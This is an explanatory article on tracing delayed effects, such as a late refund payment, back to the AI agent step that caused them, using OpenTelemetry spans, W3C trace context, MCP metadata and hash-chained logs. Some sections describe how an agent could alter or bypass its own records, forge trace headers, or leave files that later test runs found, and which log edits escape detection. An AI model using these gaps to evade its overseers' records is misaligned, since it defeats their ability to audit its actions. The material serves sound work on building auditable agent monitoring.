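# Tracing remote and delayed effects back to the AI agent step that caused them

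## Agent steps, delayed effects and the records that connect them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can query a database, run a command or refund a customer. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it prompts, carries out the tool calls in its responses and puts the results into the next prompt. An agent step is one model response and the tool calls it requests, and a run is a series of steps. A step can contain several tool calls, so a single tool call is the smallest unit that an effect can be attributed to.

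Some effects of an agent step appear at once, such as a changed row in a database that a tool writes to. Others appear later, through programs the agent never interacted with. A downstream effect is any change in a system that results from an agent step, including changes that other programs make later. Attribution is the claim that a given step caused a given effect. People make that claim when they score a test or investigate an incident, and they have to base it on records that several systems keep for other purposes.

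### A refund that arrives after the test

Suppose a shop tests a customer-service agent. A customer wants a refund for order 4127, but the return deadline has passed, so the customer should not get one. The agent issues the refund anyway. The refund then passes through a queue (where one program leaves messages for another to collect later), a nightly job and an outside company.

| Time | Event |
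|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 | In step 7 the agent calls the refund tool. The tool calls the refund service, which puts a message on a queue and answers "accepted". |
| Monday 14:15 | The observation window, the period in which the testers watch for effects, closes. |
| Monday 14:40 | A worker, a background program, takes 50 messages from the queue at once and marks the 50 orders as approved. |
| Monday 23:00 | A nightly job reads the approved orders and sends payment requests to an outside payment provider. |
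| Tuesday 10:00 | The provider reports the payment by webhook, a web request that a service sends to a customer's server when something has happened. The shop's system emails the buyer. |

At 14:15 the order database looks exactly as it would if the agent had refused. The run passes.

A common way to test agents is to check the state of the system after they finish. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), validators query the office platform before and after the agent runs, then compare the result with the expected outcome. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version for each of 507 business-workflow cases and flags extra effects such as duplicate records. This method lets the agent reach the goal by any route and catches damage that nobody thought to forbid, but it misses any effect that doesn't show in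 the database when the comparison runs.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, isolated the problem in a small constructed system. They replayed fixed tool calls, with no model involved, against a local service that acknowledged each write and then applied it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring as soon as the run stopped gave 50 successes in 200 trials, while waiting for every write to finish gave 200. The two scores disagreed in all 150 trials with a delay and in none of the 600 control trials, where the write finished before the tool call returned. Because the researchers chose the delays, the results don't estimate how often real tests go wrong, but they show that a delay of 250 milliseconds or less can change the score if the scorer doesn't wait for the write to finish.

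Published test protocols often leave a reader unable to tell. Of the ten that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed, six give the agent things like shells, browsers or long-running services without stating what happens to unfinished work before scoring. (One reviewer coded public documents only, so private safeguards may exist.)

A longer window would fix part of this. Testers who kept querying the order database until Tuesday would see the approval but still miss the payment and the email, which are recorded in other systems. Late effects can also occur during another test. When Casheekar and Tangirala let two consecutive runs share the service's state, the first run's write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which were again all the pairs with a delay. This never happened when each run had its own storage keys. If the shop's testers start a new run at 14:30, the approval at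 14:40 falls inside that run's window, and they may well blame the wrong run. The same paper cites a similar case from outside the laboratory set-up, a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left instructions and files which later test runs found and used.

### Spans, traces and other records

A span is the record of one timed operation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page from a large open-source project for collecting such records, a span holds a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. The refund tool call produces a span that opens at 14:00 and closes when the service returns "accepted". The refund service writes another span for its own work, with the tool call's span as parent. Spans that share a trace identifier form a trace. If the agent and the refund service are both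 well instrumented, the trace for this run would cover the agent's steps, the refund call and the service's work up to the queue.

The parent relation is not much help after the queue, because a span has at most one parent and the worker at 14:40 has 50 candidates. A span link can be used instead. It is a reference from one span to another that is not its parent and may belong to a different trace. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* gives batches as a typical use. The worker's span could hold 50 links, one of which would lead back to the agent's refund if the message on the queue carried the identifiers needed for the link.

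Trace context is the set of trace and span identifiers that a sender attaches to a request or message so that the receiver can join the trace. The refund tool attaches them to its request to the refund service. A trace identifier is one kind of correlation identifier, which is any value that programs copy from record to record so that someone can match the records later. The order number, 4127, is another. It will probably be in the payment request too, because the business needs it there anyway. Its drawback is that every action on the order carries it, including actions by human staff.

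Provenance is a record of which activity produced a piece of data, and from which earlier data. For the value "approved" in the row of order 4127, the provenance would include the worker's 14:40 batch and the message that the worker read. The nightly job receives no request from the worker. It only reads the row from a table, so unless something connects that row to its origin, the job's effects can be traced back only as far as the table.

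Finally, an audit log is a service's own record of who did what and when, kept for security or accountability. The payment provider's log would contain a payment request at 23:00 from the shop's account, under the nightly job's credentials, but no mention of the agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same gap among agents. Agent A hands a task to agent B, B calls an outside service through a third-party skill, and the log contains B's call but no mention of A.

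### The traceparent header

In web requests, trace context usually travels in an HTTP header named `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for it, includes this example value, which can stand for the header on the refund tool's request:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

Hyphens separate four fields of hexadecimal digits:

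- `00` is the version of the format.
- `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736`, 32 digits or 16 bytes, is the trace identifier. It should be globally unique and preferably random.
- `00f067aa0ba902b7`, 16 digits or 8 bytes, identifies the sender's span, here the refund tool call. The standard's name for this field is `parent-id`, since the sender's span becomes the parent of the span that the receiver opens.
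- `01` holds eight on/off flags, of which version 00 defines only the last. A 1 there means that the sender may have recorded its part of the trace, a 0 that it did not.

When the refund service makes its own request, it keeps the trace identifier and replaces the third field with the identifier of its current span. Each header therefore identifies the trace and the immediate sender, but no earlier spans. An investigator with a header from the fifth hop needs the stored spans in between to trace the request back to step 7. If one of those spans is missing, the investigator may still be able to identify the run from the trace identifier, assuming the harness uses one trace per run, but can't follow the spans back to the step.

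The trace identifier can disappear too. A receiver that finds no header, or one it can't parse, generates a new trace identifier. A service may also restart the trace on purpose to protect privacy, and the standard mentions authentication requests to or from external services as a possible case. Five years after the standard first came out, W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists lost context and restarted traces as the reasons traces are "often broken".

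### Origins in fault-finding

The practice of sending one identifier along a whole path predates language-model agents. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) added a task identifier to a request and modified the protocols along its path to copy it onwards, so that an operator could later rebuild the tree of operations. When a page failed on the researchers' photo-sharing site, the tree contained no report from the database, which showed that the fault was in the web server's script. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described more than two years of tracing in production at Google, using the terms "trace", "span" and "parent" that engineers still use. W3C made Trace Context a Recommendation, its label for a finished standard, in February 2020. Two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged in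 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. Its host foundation, CNCF, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

The engineers behind these systems mostly wanted to know why a request was slow or where it had failed. Google also ran nearly all of a request's path itself. Its developers shared a few common libraries, so the Dapper team could trace almost every production process by adding code to those libraries. Only 73 applications out of thousands needed some manual work. X-Trace had a more ambitious design, in which separate organisations pass on a common identifier and each controls its own reports, but each organisation still had to adopt it.

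Finding out who caused an effect requires the trace of that particular event, which sampling may discard. Dapper's first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. That is enough for performance work, because any pattern worth finding in a busy service occurs thousands of times. The refund for order 4127 happens once, so at that rate there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that its trace is kept.

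Merged work is a worse problem. If a program combined several traced requests into one operation, Dapper's records made only one of them appear responsible, and X-Trace had no natural way to represent the merger. That limitation is tolerable when studying disk writes, but for the worker at 14:40 it would mean attributing fifty approvals to one order, most likely not the agent's.

Tracing also depends on who controls the systems along the path and who writes the identifiers. The payment provider runs its own systems and has no particular reason to keep the shop's trace identifier. W3C also warns that a malicious caller can forge trace identifiers. Performance engineers working inside one company can mostly ignore this, but it is harder to ignore when investigating an agent that can run commands, because the agent can write its own headers.

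### Which run, which step, and whether the step was the cause

"Attribution" can refer to three separate questions: which agent run an effect came from, which step of that run it came from, and whether that step caused it. Evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Crude evidence may be enough to identify the run. If the testers give each run its own customer account, any record containing that account points to the run, with or without a trace. Outside a test, even identifying the run can be hard. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses cases where people see an agent do harm and can't find out who operates it. Its protocol plants recognisable pieces of content, called canaries, to connect the behaviour they saw with the model vendor's logs and so recover the session and the account behind it.

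Knowing which session an effect came from doesn't identify the step that caused it. Suppose the "accepted" response in step 7 had been lost on its way back, and the agent had called the refund tool again in step 9. Both calls would belong to the same run and carry the same order number, and the shop might pay twice. To tell which payment came from which call, an investigator needs a value specific to each tool call that was kept through the queue, the table and the provider. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring how often this kind of recovery succeeds, as the fraction of actions for which the full chain of responsibility can be rebuilt. It regards identifying who caused an outcome as a largely open problem when several agents delegate to one another.

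Even an unbroken chain from the payment back to step 7 doesn't fully establish that step 7 caused the payment. The customer may also have filed a refund request on the website at 13:50, in which case the same batch would have approved the order anyway. Or the agent may have summarised the return policy wrongly in step 3, and step 7 merely acted on that summary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) counts step-level logging among the coarse methods of attribution, and points out that agents paraphrase evidence, compress it into memory and pass it through tools before it influences an action. A trace can establish that one operation started another, but it can't show whether the customer would have received the money without step 7, because that run never took place. Answering that question requires some kind of comparison, such as a rerun with that step removed.

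## Recording each agent step

An investigator can trace Tuesday's payment back to step 7 only if the step had an identifier and a program recorded it on Monday. "The seventh response" is a poor identifier because some harnesses cut old messages from long transcripts, and a restarted run may begin counting again. The identifier must be unique, and it must exist before the refund tool sends its request so that the tool can pass it on.

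Model APIs commonly supply an identifier for each response and another for each tool call that the response requests. The response identifier can stand for the whole step, and the tool-call identifier shows which call an effect came from. The difficulty is getting both into a single record that outlasts the run.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and for their attributes (the named values that a span holds). Tools from different makers can then read one another's records. Its conventions for generative AI include four types of span that matter here:

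- `invoke_agent` covers one invocation of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a client version for agents on a remote service and an internal version for agents in the caller's own process.
- `chat` covers one call to a model.
- `execute_tool` covers one execution of a tool.
- `invoke_workflow` covers a process that coordinates several agents. A framework should only write this span if it can tell a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, whose "crews" are separate from its agents, should write it, while Google's ADK reports its workflow agents as `invoke_agent`.

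None of the nine predefined operation names stands for a step, and an `invoke_agent` span usually covers much more than one step. According to Cloudflare's *Tracing*, on the hosting company's platform the span covers a turn, which runs from one request to the agent through its reply, and each turn gets its own trace. A customer who sends three messages therefore produces three traces, and an investigator who has only one of the trace identifiers can find that turn but not the whole run.

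Four identifiers fill in the rest. In the table, "recommended" means that instrumentation, the code that writes the spans, should normally include the value.

| Attribute | Identifies | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | A conversation or session | `invoke_agent` and `chat` spans, when available |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent, across all its runs | `invoke_agent` spans, when applicable |
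| `gen_ai.response.id` | One model response | `chat` spans, recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | One requested tool call | `execute_tool` spans, recommended if available |

The conversation identifier joins the three traces. Honeycomb, which sells a tool for viewing traces, requires it on every span of a conversation, whereas the conventions don't list it for `execute_tool`. The agent identifier is less useful because it may not distinguish one run from another. Cloudflare's example, `booking-agent-production`, is the same for every run of that agent.

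### The span tree for step 7

Here is the part of the trace around the refund, with invented names. The tool span has the identifier from the `traceparent` header in the previous section.

```
invoke_agent refund-helper            conversation conv_88
├── ...                               (steps 1 to 6)
├── chat model-x                      response resp_7
├── execute_tool issue_refund         tool call call_7a
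│   │                                 span 00f067aa0ba902b7
│   └── POST /refunds                 (refund service)
└── chat model-x                      response resp_8
```

Step 7 consists of the second and third branches. The `chat` span records the model call that produced the refund decision, and the `execute_tool` span records the tool call that issued the refund. The two spans are siblings under `invoke_agent` because the model call ends when the response arrives, before the harness reads the response and runs the tool. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, and Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry documentation for the coding agent harness Claude Code, show the same arrangement with slightly different span names.

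Following parent spans up from the refund service therefore leads to the tool call and then to the whole turn, skipping the decision. To get from `execute_tool` to the right `chat` span, an investigator needs a value that both spans contain, and the obvious candidate is `call_7a`.

That join fails with default settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines no dedicated field on the `chat` span for tool-call identifiers. They appear only inside the recorded messages, which a user has to switch on. Without those messages, `call_7a` is only on the tool span and `resp_7` is only on the chat span.

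Turning on message recording solves this, but each model call receives the conversation so far as input, so `call_7a` also appears in the input messages of step 8, step 9 and so on. The step that requested the refund is the one with `call_7a` in its *output* messages.

Without messages, an investigator can use the order of spans to infer which model call requested a tool. The refund tool started after one `chat` span ended and before the next began, so the earlier call probably requested it. This inference is good enough for a single agent that works one step at a time. Claude Code also records whether each model response contained a tool call, which rules out some candidates. But if the harness runs several subagents at once under one parent, their model calls and tool calls interleave, and the order is only weak evidence of which call requested which tool.

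A harness can avoid the problem cheaply, because at the moment it starts the tool it has the response in memory. It could put a span link on the tool span pointing to the `chat` span, or open an extra span for the step and make both operations its children. Copying the values is probably the sturdier choice, since a link or a parent is only useful while the other span survives. The `shop.` attributes below are the shop's own additions to the conventions:

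```
execute_tool issue_refund
  gen_ai.tool.call.id    call_7a
  shop.response.id       resp_7
  shop.run.id            run_0412
  shop.step              7
  shop.attempt           1
```

The phrase "if available" in the conventions allows for models and frameworks that don't supply a tool-call identifier. When none is supplied, the harness has to generate one, for instance from the run, the step and the call's position in the response.

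Subagents add a level to the trace. In Claude Code, a subagent's model and tool spans are nested under the span for the tool call that the main agent used to start it. If the shop's agent had handed the refund to a subagent, the trace would contain two relevant steps: the subagent's step that called the refund tool, and the main agent's step that delegated the task. An attribution should specify which step it refers to.

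### Parallel calls, retries and postponed calls

Suppose the response in step 7 had requested two refunds, for orders 4127 and 4131. The harness might run both at the same time, and the trace would then show two `execute_tool issue_refund` spans with the same parent, the same name and nearly the same times. Both spans would also share the response identifier `resp_7`. The tool-call identifiers `call_7a` and `call_7b` would distinguish the spans but not show which order each was for, because recording arguments is also off by default. Either the harness has to record the order number, or the refund service has to store the tool-call identifier with the order number.

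Retries come in several kinds, and each leaves a different pattern.

If a model request times out, the harness may send it again. Claude Code keeps one span for the request and adds an event for each attempt, each with its own client request identifier. The provider may have finished a response that never reached the harness, so its records could contain a tool call, such as one to issue a refund, that no harness carried out.

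If the refund service doesn't answer, the harness may repeat the tool's request without asking the model. Both requests then belong to `call_7a` because the model made only one decision, so the record needs an attempt number or a span identifier to distinguish them. When the agent decides to try again, as it does in the example when it calls the refund tool a second time in step 9, the new call comes from a new model response and has its own tool-call identifier.

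Tool-call identifiers help explain a double payment. If both payments trace back to the same identifier, this suggests that the harness, or something after it, repeated the request. If the identifiers differ, the agent requested the payment twice.

Some calls also run long after the model requested them. A `claude_code.tool` span includes the time spent waiting for a person to approve the call, and a child span covers only the execution. If someone approved the refund at 14:12, the tool span would still start at 14:00, so an investigator should compare the refund service's log with the child span. Claude Code can postpone a tool call until someone resumes the session. It saves the trace context of the turn that postponed the call, so the later spans join that turn's trace. In a harness without this feature, the postponed call would appear under whatever the agent was doing when the call ran.

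### What the default settings leave out

OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, on the grounds that they are often large and may contain personal data. Tool arguments and results are opt-in for similar reasons. For step 7 the effect is this:

| Question about step 7 | Attribute | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran? | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
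| For which order and amount? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| What did the refund service answer? | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| What had the customer written? | `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| What rules did the agent have? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Which other tools could it have used? | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |

The missing arguments are the biggest problem. An investigator who starts from the payment knows the order number, 4127, but the agent's trace doesn't contain it. If the shop's agents issued forty refunds that hour, any of forty tool calls could be the right one. The missing messages matter once the investigator has found the call and wants to know what led the agent to make it. If the agent misread the return policy in step 3, the evidence was in messages that nobody saved.

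For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. Instrumentation that supports a hook for such uploads should call it whether or not sampling keeps the span, so the text of step 7 could survive even if its trace does not. As of the April 2026 text, a common format for the references was still to be defined. A harness can also copy a few chosen arguments into their own attributes. An order number, for example, takes up little space and reveals far less than a customer's messages.

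Products differ widely in what they record by default. Claude Code writes no traces until a user turns them on, and prompts, tool details and tool content must each be turned on separately. Even with all of these on, it cuts recorded content at about 60 KB, so a value near the end of a long tool result is lost. Another setting saves complete request and response bodies to disk. Of two frameworks that run on Cloudflare's platform, Think stores no message or tool payloads by default, while Flue stores messages, instructions, arguments and results. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains that organisations using the company's Office add-ins can have a full audit trail, with prompts and tool inputs and outputs, sent to their own collector (a program that receives telemetry).

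An investigator should therefore find out which settings were in force that day. Otherwise they can't tell whether an argument is missing because the tool took none or because the harness didn't record it.

### Status of the conventions

The agent conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels the documents and nearly all the attributes discussed here "Development". In 2026 the project moved the conventions out of its main set into a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old address, states that the project no longer maintains that page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the repository still marked the conventions as Development and had no official release.

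Secondary pages can give a different impression. Business Tech Navigator describes a "release" that standardises how software records agent planning and tool execution. It lists an attribute, `gen_ai.tool.status`, that doesn't appear in OpenTelemetry's April definition of the `execute_tool` span. Anyone relying on an attribute should look it up in the repository.

The generative AI conventions changed in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, according to a review of the releases by the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and 1.41 added `invoke_workflow` and split `invoke_agent` in two. Some changes directly affect linking. An earlier text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommended a response identifier on `invoke_agent` spans. The late-April text no longer lists one for the client version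 of that span, so a program that calls a remote agent may have only the conversation and agent identifiers to record.

OpenTelemetry also recommends that instrumentation based on version 1.36 or earlier keep writing the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in the same run can follow different versions. OpenClaw, another agent harness, names its model-call spans `openclaw.model.call` unless the user sets the opt-in variable. Claude Code still writes the old name `gen_ai.system`.

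An attribute with a standard name may also hold something other than what the conventions specify. In the conventions, `gen_ai.response.id` identifies the model's completion, but Claude Code fills it with the identifier of the API request. An investigator who searched a store of model responses for that value might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the response was missing. It helps to test each join on a known step before using it on a disputed one, and to save the instrumentation version with the traces.

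### Support on agent platforms

Support has nevertheless spread to the platforms that run agents. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced trace export for its hosted agents, model API and software libraries. The feature is in public beta and follows the OpenTelemetry agent conventions. Hosted agents and the API send agent turns, model calls and tool uses as ordinary traces to a destination that the customer sets in Anthropic's console. The libraries export traces automatically.

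This matters most for hosted agents, because Anthropic runs the harness and the customer can't add code to it. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, offers a wrapper that traces a hosted session's events as they reach the customer. The wrapper records only top-level events because it doesn't yet support the separate stream that subagents report through. If a subagent issued the refund, that step would be missing from the wrapper's trace.

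Frameworks without built-in support need separately written instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that writing it takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### Where to keep the record

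A program can record a step in four places: the agent's process (the shell or container where its commands run), the harness, a gateway (a proxy that relays traffic to models or tools), and the model provider's systems. The location determines what the record covers and whether the agent could tamper with it.

| Place | Can record | Misses | What the agent could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Commands, file changes, requests made by scripts | Model responses, unless the harness copies them in | Any log it has permission to write to |
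| Harness | Model responses, tool calls and their results | What happens inside a script or a remote service | Settings and local logs, if it runs under the same user account |
| Gateway | Full requests and responses on its routes | Tools that run locally, and traffic that takes another route | Nothing already stored, but it may be able to go around the gateway |
| Model provider | Model requests and responses, plus tool calls if it hosts the agent | Execution of tools on the customer's side | Nothing already stored |

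The harness is the natural main recorder because it is the only component that handles the response, the tool call and the outgoing request, and so can write `resp_7`, `call_7a` and the span identifier into one record. But it is often poorly isolated from the agent. For example, a coding agent on a developer's laptop may run shell commands under the same account as the harness, and could then edit the harness's settings or delete its local files.

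An administrator can set the address that telemetry goes to, and Claude Code then discards any conflicting address a developer has set. But unless the administrator also sets the exporter, the component that sends the records, a developer can still turn traces off or print them to the screen. Before version 2.1.217, a developer's setting could also redirect one type of telemetry to another address. Anthropic describes these controls in terms of developers, but an agent that can edit a developer's settings file has the same options.

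Delays in exporting spans can also cause records to be lost. Claude Code sends spans in batches, by default every five seconds, and a tracing library normally exports a span only once it has ended. A command that killed the harness just after the refund could destroy the only local record of it. For actions with lasting effects, the harness should write a short record before it runs the tool and immediately send that record to another machine.

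Operators can run a gateway outside the agent's reach and use it to store complete prompts and responses, including tool-call identifiers. Its only record of what a local tool did is the result that the harness later sends to the model. The agent can also bypass the gateway unless the network blocks other routes. Gateway records may lack trace identifiers too. Claude Code, by default, doesn't send its `traceparent` header with model requests to addresses other than Anthropic's, because some proxies reject unfamiliar headers, so a user has to turn this on.

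The provider's record is the hardest for the agent to alter. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング* ("session tracing") explains that developers using its hosted agents can view a session's events and each tool call with its result in the console, or fetch the raw events through the API. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, it also stores a span link to the provider's trace of each model request, so the two records can be connected without matching them by time. However, the provider is a separate company that decides how long to keep the data. If the customer runs the tools, the provider also relies entirely on the harness to report what they returned.

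A sensible arrangement is to keep the main record in the harness, under an account the agent can't use, and a second one at the gateway or the provider. The two are easy to compare if both contain tool-call identifiers. Every call the model requested should have a matching `execute_tool` span in the harness's record. If a span is missing, the model's response may have been lost on its way back, or a person may have refused permission for the call (Claude Code records these refusals). If neither explains the gap, the harness's record is incomplete.

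### Hash chains and outside witnesses

Even on a safe machine, the operator could edit a record, perhaps long afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing a single character produces an unrelated value. In a chained log, each record's hash covers its own text and the previous record's hash.

| Record | Text | Hash |
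|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:04, `call_7a`, issue refund for order 4127 | H(text 1) = `9c1e` |
| 2 | 14:00:05, `call_7a`, answer "accepted" | H(`9c1e` + text 2) = `47b0` |
| 3 | 14:00:09, `resp_8`, reply to customer | H(`47b0` + text 3) = `e2d5` |

(The hashes are invented and far too short. Real ones, such as those from SHA-256, have 64 hexadecimal digits.)

Suppose somebody later changes the order number in record 1 to 4172. Recomputing its hash gives, say, `05fa`, which doesn't match the stored `9c1e`. They can overwrite the stored value as well, but the hash of record 2 was computed from `9c1e`, so record 2 then fails the check. Replacing record 2's hash makes record 3 fail. Deleting record 2 also makes record 3 fail, because record 3's hash was computed from record 2's.

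Someone who edits a record can recompute the whole chain so that it is consistent, but it will then end in a value other than `e2d5`. Only someone who noted `e2d5` at the time can detect the change. Cutting records off the end is also undetectable from the log alone, because the first two records still form a valid chain without record 3. Guaranteeing that no record has changed therefore requires a copy of the latest hash, and preferably the number of records, in a place the log's operator can't alter. If the harness sends both to such a place every minute, only the records since the last deposit can be rewritten undetected.

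None of this helps if the harness never wrote records 1 and 2. The chain would then begin with the reply to the customer, and every hash in it would be correct. The hashes can't show that a log is complete, because they are calculated only from the records it contains. A false entry would also have a correct hash, which matters if an agent can influence what the harness writes.

Detecting that an event was never recorded requires evidence from a system outside the chain. The provider's logs can show that the model requested `call_7a`, and the refund service's logs can show that a request arrived at 14:00:04. If either log has an entry with no counterpart in the chain, the chain is incomplete, even if all its hashes match.

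An action has to be recorded by a system that it can't bypass. If the agent had run a script that contacted the refund service directly, the provider's record would contain a shell command and perhaps the name of a file, and the harness would have recorded a successful call to the shell tool. Only the refund service would have recorded the refund request itself.

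## Passing the identifier through tool calls and web requests

So far the refund tool has run inside the harness. Many harnesses instead call their tools through a separate program, a tool server, which contacts the service that does the work. If the shop does this, step 7 involves two requests, one from the harness to the tool server and one from the tool server to the refund service, and both have to carry the trace context.

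On each hop the sender injects the trace context and the receiver extracts it. In OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, injecting means writing the identifiers into a carrier, a part of the message that can hold extra data, such as the headers of a web request. Extracting means reading them out again on the other side. For the refund, the two hops carry these `traceparent` values:

```
harness to tool server
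00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

tool server to refund service
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-53995c3f42cd8ad8-01
```

1. The harness opens span `00f067aa0ba902b7` for the tool call and injects that identifier together with the trace identifier.
2. The tool server extracts both. It opens its own span, `53995c3f42cd8ad8`, in the same trace and records the harness's span as the parent.
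3. For its request to the refund service, the tool server keeps the trace identifier and puts its own span identifier in the third field.
4. The refund service extracts the new value and opens a span whose parent is `53995c3f42cd8ad8`.

The final field, which holds the recording flag, may also change at each hop. (Many libraries open an extra span for the outgoing request and send that span's identifier. The chain gets longer but works the same way.)

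If both spans still exist, an investigator who starts at the refund service finds the tool server's span first, then the harness's span with `call_7a` on it.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for messages between harnesses and tool servers. A tool server on the same machine often runs as a child process of the harness, which writes messages to the server's standard input. That channel has no HTTP headers. Remote servers do receive MCP messages over HTTP, but the headers there belong to the web request, and a proxy that unpacks the message and sends a fresh request may not copy them. MCP therefore has a place for trace context inside the message, a field called `_meta`. The refund call would look like this, leaving out the protocol's own required `_meta` entries:

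```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "4127" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` is a poor correlation identifier. It only has to differ from the `id` of other requests that are still waiting for a response, so a client may use 12 again an hour later. It can also change within a single tool call, because a client whose response stream breaks must send the request again with a new `id`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). If the first request had already reached the refund service, the shop could pay the refund for `call_7a` twice, and the two requests would have different `id` values. The same revision removed MCP's session header, which investigators could otherwise have used to group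 calls.

SEP-414, a proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, reserves three keys in `_meta` for trace context: `traceparent`, `tracestate` (extra data for particular tracing products) and `baggage`. MCP's other reserved keys mostly have a prefix such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/`. These three are exempt because software already used the names without a prefix, and the MCP project warned that traces would break if some developers added one and others didn't. SEP-414 has Final status, and the protocol revision of 28 July 2026 includes it. It specifies the keys' names and formats but doesn't require anyone to send them.

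The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects editors and other client programs to coding agents, has a matching convention. It lets a trace that begins in an editor continue into the agent's run. Cole (2025) drafted the convention in November 2025, partly to stop one program from writing `traceparent` while another looked for `otel.traceparent`. The project added it to the documentation within a week and marked the proposal completed in June 2026.

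Whether any of this works in practice depends on the software kit, the library that developers use to build MCP clients and servers:

- The Python kit does the work at both ends. Kludex (2026), in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*, made it inject the keys when it sends a request and extract them when it receives one. But if nobody has configured tracing on the client, the injection writes nothing.
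- The C# kit also passes trace context on by itself, according to Cole.
- The Ruby kit only hands the keys over. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that they reach the tool's code untouched, and that the developer has to connect them to a tracing library. The code change behind this, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, follows the TypeScript kit's approach.
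- Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, injects the keys into outgoing tool calls. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* adds that if the injection fails, the framework logs the error and sends the call anyway. That is sensible for the customer, but it means a refund can go out without trace context.
- LangChain's JavaScript adapter for MCP sends only the tool's name and arguments, according to a forum reply to star67's *Feature Request*, so a harness built on it has no way to fill in `_meta`.

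Switching telemetry off can also stop trace context from being passed on. FastMCP, another framework, has an "off" mode that stops it from writing its own spans and from passing on trace context. A separate mode stops only the spans.

### Baggage

Baggage is a set of key-value pairs that programs pass along with the trace context. The sender can choose any keys, so the harness could attach this to the refund:

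```
baggage: shop.run.id=run_0412,shop.tool_call.id=call_7a
```

The refund service would then receive `call_7a` directly and could store it next to order 4127. The link to step 7 would hold even if sampling discarded the tool server's span.

Baggage has drawbacks too. Tracing libraries generally forward it without writing it into spans or logs, so the refund service has to copy the value into its own record. Baggage is also sent with every later request made in the same context, including requests to other companies, and OpenTelemetry advises against putting personal data or credentials in it. Some gateways don't forward it for that reason. IBM's MCP gateway has a setting that removes baggage from requests to external servers but still sends `traceparent`, so the step identifier may be missing from an otherwise complete trace.

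Opinions differ on what belongs in baggage. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents on the Kubernetes container platform, uses baggage to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agent. This user identifier would be useful to an auditor, but it is more sensitive than a tool-call identifier, which is meaningless without the harness's records.

It seems worth sending the tool-call identifier in baggage within the shop's own systems and removing it before requests leave them. The harness has to set a new value for each call. If `call_7a` were still set during step 8, the refund service would attribute step 8's requests to step 7.

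### Tool servers and proxies that lose the field

When the identifier gets lost between two programs, there are usually two traces instead of one. The harness's tool span has no children, and the next program's span has no parent and a new trace identifier. *MCP Tracing*, a guide from the tracing software maker Langfuse, describes separate traces as the default for MCP clients and servers.

Several faults look like this and can't be told apart from the traces alone. A quick way to find out which one occurred is to make a test call and capture the message both as it leaves the harness and as it reaches the tool server.

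| `traceparent` on leaving the harness | `traceparent` on arrival | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | The harness or its kit doesn't inject |
| Present | Missing | A proxy dropped it |
| Present | Present | The tool server doesn't extract |

If the tool server never reads the field, the fix is to upgrade its SDK or add a few lines that pass the value to a tracing library. It helps to check the field names first, because the client and server may use different ones. In a demonstration from the AI Engineer World's Fair 2025, the client sent separate fields such as `traceId` and `spanId` in `_meta`. The demonstration's server read them correctly, but a server that only looks for `traceparent` would find nothing.

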